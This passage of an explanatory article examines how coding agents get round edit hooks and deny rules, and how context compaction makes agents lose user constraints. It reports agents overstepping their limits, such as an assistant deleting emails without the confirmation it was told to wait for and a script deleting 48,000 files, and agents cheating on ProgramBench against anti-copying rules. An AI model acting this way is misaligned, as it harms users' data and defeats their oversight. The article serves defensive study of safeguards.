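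The user then makes the script executable and registers it in `.claude/settings.json` as a `PreToolUse` hook, with the matcher `Edit|Write` so that it runs before the agent's two main file-editing tools. Finally, the user asks the agent to add a comment to a file in `billing/` and confirms that the edit fails. This test is useful because a broken hook can fail silently. For example, if `jq` isn't installed, the script gets an empty path and allows every edit.

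This hook stops direct edits, but an agent has other ways to change a file. Anthropic warns that a hook on `Edit|Write` doesn't run when the agent uses a shell command. A permission rule that denies `Edit(/billing/**)` covers more routes, and a sandbox covers some that the permission rule misses:

| How the agent changes a file in `billing/` | Hook on `Edit` and `Write` | `Edit` deny rule | Sandbox that protects the folder |
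| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main editing tools | Blocks | Blocks | Doesn't apply |
| Notebook-editing tool | Misses | Blocks | Doesn't apply |
| Shell command that sends its output to a named file | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Program or script that opens the file itself | Misses | Misses | Blocks |

An agent can take the last route without trying to get around the rule. If asked to tidy the code, it might run a formatter on the whole project, which would rewrite `billing/` too. The script that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 also opened folders itself, so neither an edit hook nor an `Edit` deny rule would have stopped it.

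The sandbox applies to programs that a shell command starts, but Anthropic leaves it off by default, and the agent's built-in file tools run outside it. Someone who wants to protect a folder therefore needs both the sandbox and a deny rule. A merge check that rejects any change to `billing/` also helps because it works however the agent made the change, as long as the agent can't alter the check.

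The agent may also be able to change the hook. Claude Code treats the `.claude` folder as protected, but a user can choose a mode that skips permission prompts, including the ones for that folder. Anthropic recommends using this mode only in isolated environments.

Some rules can't be written as a list of paths. The person who wrote "do not edit anything in `billing/`" may have meant "do not change what customers pay". Even with a hook that blocks edits to that folder, an agent could change every invoice by editing a shared rounding function in another folder. Claude Code lets users write a hook that asks a second model to judge each action. This could catch the change, but it again relies on a model's judgement. A test that recalculates some known invoices and compares the totals would be more reliable, and the team could require it to pass before any merge.

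## What happens to instructions when a long session is summarised

A rule that a user types into the chat can disappear before the session ends. File contents and command output fill the agent's context window. When it is nearly full, most scaffolds replace the earlier part of the session with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the model no longer receives it.

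### How compaction works

Suppose a user begins a session by typing "Don't touch `billing/` while we redo the checkout page". The scaffold counts the session's tokens (the word fragments a model processes, not the credentials in the PocketOS case). Compaction usually starts when the session fills 90 to 95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The scaffold then sends the model the history and asks for a summary. In OpenCode, the open-source scaffold they used, the request covers finished work, current work, files being changed, next steps and any user constraints that should persist. OpenCode then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

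The `billing/` rule now depends on a line or two of the summary. If the summary includes "User: do not change `billing/`", the agent still has the rule. If it includes only "`billing/` unchanged so far", the agent has a record of past edits but no ban on future ones. The summary might also omit the folder and list "fix the invoice total at checkout" as the next step. The agent could then edit `billing/` with no rule against it.

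A long session can be summarised many times. The model writes the second summary from the first one and the work done since, so a rule missing from the first summary will return only if the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. Summaries also have little room for such rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that models typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860.

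### Which instructions the scaffold reloads

In Claude Code, the outcome depends on how the instruction entered the session. This table combines Anthropic's *Explore the context window* with its current documentation:

| Where the user put the rule | After compaction |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code reads the file again and adds it back |
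| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain file paths | Gone until the agent opens a matching file |
| Chat message | Present only if the summary includes it |
| Hook | Still runs, because it isn't part of the context |

Anthropic therefore advises users to move a chat instruction into CLAUDE.md if it needs to last. It says users can also start compaction themselves with `/compact` and add a note about what to keep, though a model still has to act on the note.

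Other scaffolds may work differently. Nobody has published a record showing whether Replit's scaffold compacted Jason Lemkin's session, so it is unknown whether his code freeze instruction was lost this way.

### Emails deleted after a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. Wang and colleagues built an experiment to imitate the incident.

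In one test, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool. Whenever the agent stopped, a script told it to keep going but never approved a deletion. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it and the script told the agent to continue.

In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary left the rule out (37%). This is good evidence that losing the rule caused most of the deletions. But the sessions came from 20 random seeds, each combined with five wordings of the message to continue, so they are not 100 independent trials.

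Wang and colleagues then repeated the part after compaction, this time restating the rule in the user's next message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The cause may be other mistakes in the summary, which restating the rule doesn't correct. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

### Why one study found 17% and another 81%

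In a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions and inserted them, one at a time, into long records of chats, tool use and web research. After compaction, another model checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, 17% survived.

That average combines results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes the tokens it scores as least useful. Both lost almost every instruction. The published figures average about 9% for summaries by open-weight models and 50% for those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

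Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions in which Claude Code had compacted the history into a summary. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand, and found that the next summary lost 19% of them. Only 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build) were lost, compared with 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what not to do or touch). When a different model judged the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5%, but feature requirements still survived best.

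Both the 17% and the 81% can be right, because the studies measured different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, and it is hard to summarise a coding task without mentioning what the agent is building. Wang and colleagues counted only instructions that could be removed without changing the task's goal, which rules out feature requirements. For someone who has typed "don't touch `billing/`", the relevant figure from the real sessions is the 63% of scope exclusions that were kept in the summary.

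The summarising models and the instructions also differed. An inserted instruction appears once, in a conversation that may be unrelated to it, whereas a real user's rule usually concerns the work at hand. To check how much this matters, Wang and colleagues tested 126 real constraints from GitHub issues. Summaries by open-weight models kept 21 to 29% of them, which is well above 9% but far below 81%. Real instructions are therefore kept more often, but most of the gap probably comes from the models and the mix of instructions. Some may also come from the judging, because Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict, while Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it.

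### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Salle and colleagues also tested agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without access to its source code. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing from the tenth, although the scaffold's instructions for the summaries explicitly called for constraints.

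On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The two GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries. Part of the rise from one missing rule to two could therefore come from the changing mix of models.

In the appendix to Salle and colleagues' paper, Claude Opus 4.6 first broke a rule before the session was first summarised in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their claim that cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules can't have started it, is therefore supported only for Opus 4.6. Most of the GPT models' violations came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule. But their summaries dropped most rules almost every time, so a violation at any random point would usually have followed such a summary.

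A more direct test compares the rules that summaries dropped with those they kept. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the dropped rules and 0.3% of the kept ones, but there were only 26 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%), a difference that could also be chance. They broke none of the six dropped scope exclusions that came up again.

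*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much clearer effect under controlled conditions. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some harmless work, and was then asked to do something the policy prohibited. Seven models never broke a policy when they had the full history. After the history was compacted once, they broke the policy in 30% of sessions.

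Chen also edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. Because only the policy's presence changed, this is stronger evidence that omitting the policy causes violations than the timing of violations on ProgramBench.

The policy's placement also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction when the policy was an ordinary user instruction, but didn't rise when it was in a system message that the scaffold preserved.

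The 30% figure doesn't predict what a coding agent will do in normal use, because Chen forced the summaries to be short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. The effect was also concentrated in arbitrary office rules, where violations rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway. In the task closest to Lemkin's case, a ban on deleting a production database, violations rose by 14 points.

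### Lost instructions or weakened attention

Models can also follow a rule less reliably while it is still in the context window. Gamage (2026) tested this without compaction in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Models read a policy with eight formatting rules, then worked through a simulated server problem. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points.

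Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the required incident number every time. Gamage explains the difference in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more or less weight to different parts of its context. In this account, an old rule competes with more text for attention as the conversation grows. Each time the model writes a required phrase, it adds a reminder of the rule to the context, but obeying a prohibition adds no such reminder.

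Gamage didn't measure attention, and the results allow other explanations. For example, a model that wrongly uses bullet points once may copy them from its own earlier reply. Results for each rule are available for only four of the twelve models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any. Even Mistral Large 3 mostly kept three of the five prohibitions. In two other models, Gamage compared adding descriptions of cloud tools with adding neutral text of similar length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the effect in one model and none in the other, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

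Chen argues that agents break policies because summarising deletes them, rather than because the history is long. The evidence is that GLM-5.1 never broke a policy that was still visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. That history is too short to rule out length as a cause, since Gamage's conversations reached about 35,000 tokens and some models in Claude Code have context windows of a million.

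The best evidence on longer histories comes from Wang and colleagues. They gave gpt-oss-120b a full history of about 100,000 tokens, with the instruction still near the beginning, and asked it to choose between two responses. It chose the compliant one 59 to 71% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% when there was no instruction. When they put the instruction at the end of a compacted history, compliance was above 93%. So the instruction had much less effect in the full history, even though it was still there.

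In a related test, the model could act freely with tools. Leaving out responses too unclear to judge, it followed the instruction 99.7% of the time when it came at the end of a compacted history, 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after ordinary compaction. Distance and length therefore seem to have lowered compliance by about 26 percentage points and compaction by another 42, so both explanations appear to be right, at least for this model.

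But a long history doesn't always weaken a rule. In the inbox experiment, the same model went up to 100,000 tokens without deleting any emails. Perhaps seeing that it had been making suggestions and waiting helped it remember the rule.

A larger context window helps with only one of these problems. It postpones compaction, but it also lets more text build up after the rule.

### Pinning and restating

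Pinning means storing standing instructions apart from the summary and adding them back after each compaction. This deals with both problems because it restores lost rules and places them near the end of the context. Claude Code does a simple version of this by reloading the whole CLAUDE.md file.

Wang and colleagues extended pinning to instructions given in chat. A small model reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. The list captured 90.3–95.1% of the inserted instructions, depending on the type of conversation, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93.4–96.3%. Telling the summarising model to preserve every constraint worked less well, raising retention in the chat conversations from 1–3% to 25–38%.

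The inserted instructions were easier for the small model to recognise than those of many real users would be. By default, they began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that they should last. The small model is instructed to discard anything that might apply only to the current task, so it could well skip "don't touch `billing/` while we redo the checkout page". It also did worst on rules about actions, capturing 88% of them. Wang and colleagues explain how it adds rules to the list but don't describe a way to remove one, so a code freeze could stay there after the user has lifted it.

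In Chen's main test, pinning the exact text of the policy reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It added only about 47 tokens, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of the actions that the policy allowed. But pinning works only if the scaffold can extract the rule as a quote, which excludes anything the user only implied. The agent can also be misled about whether the rule still applies. When a fake operator message later cancelled the policy, agents with a pinned policy broke it in 17% of sessions.

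Users whose scaffold has no pinning can restate a rule themselves. Gamage recommends doing so at least every 7 turns for one model and every 10 for another, but didn't test this. Wang and colleagues found that, with one of their summarising methods, an instruction in the first message of a tool-use session survived 36% of the time, compared with 80% for one in the last message before compaction. A Claude Code user could therefore repeat the rule and then immediately run `/compact`, rather than wait for automatic compaction.

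Pinning or restating a rule only ensures that the model has it. McMillan's agents often missed a rule that was in their rules file, so a folder that must not change still needs enforced protection, such as a sandbox and a deny rule.
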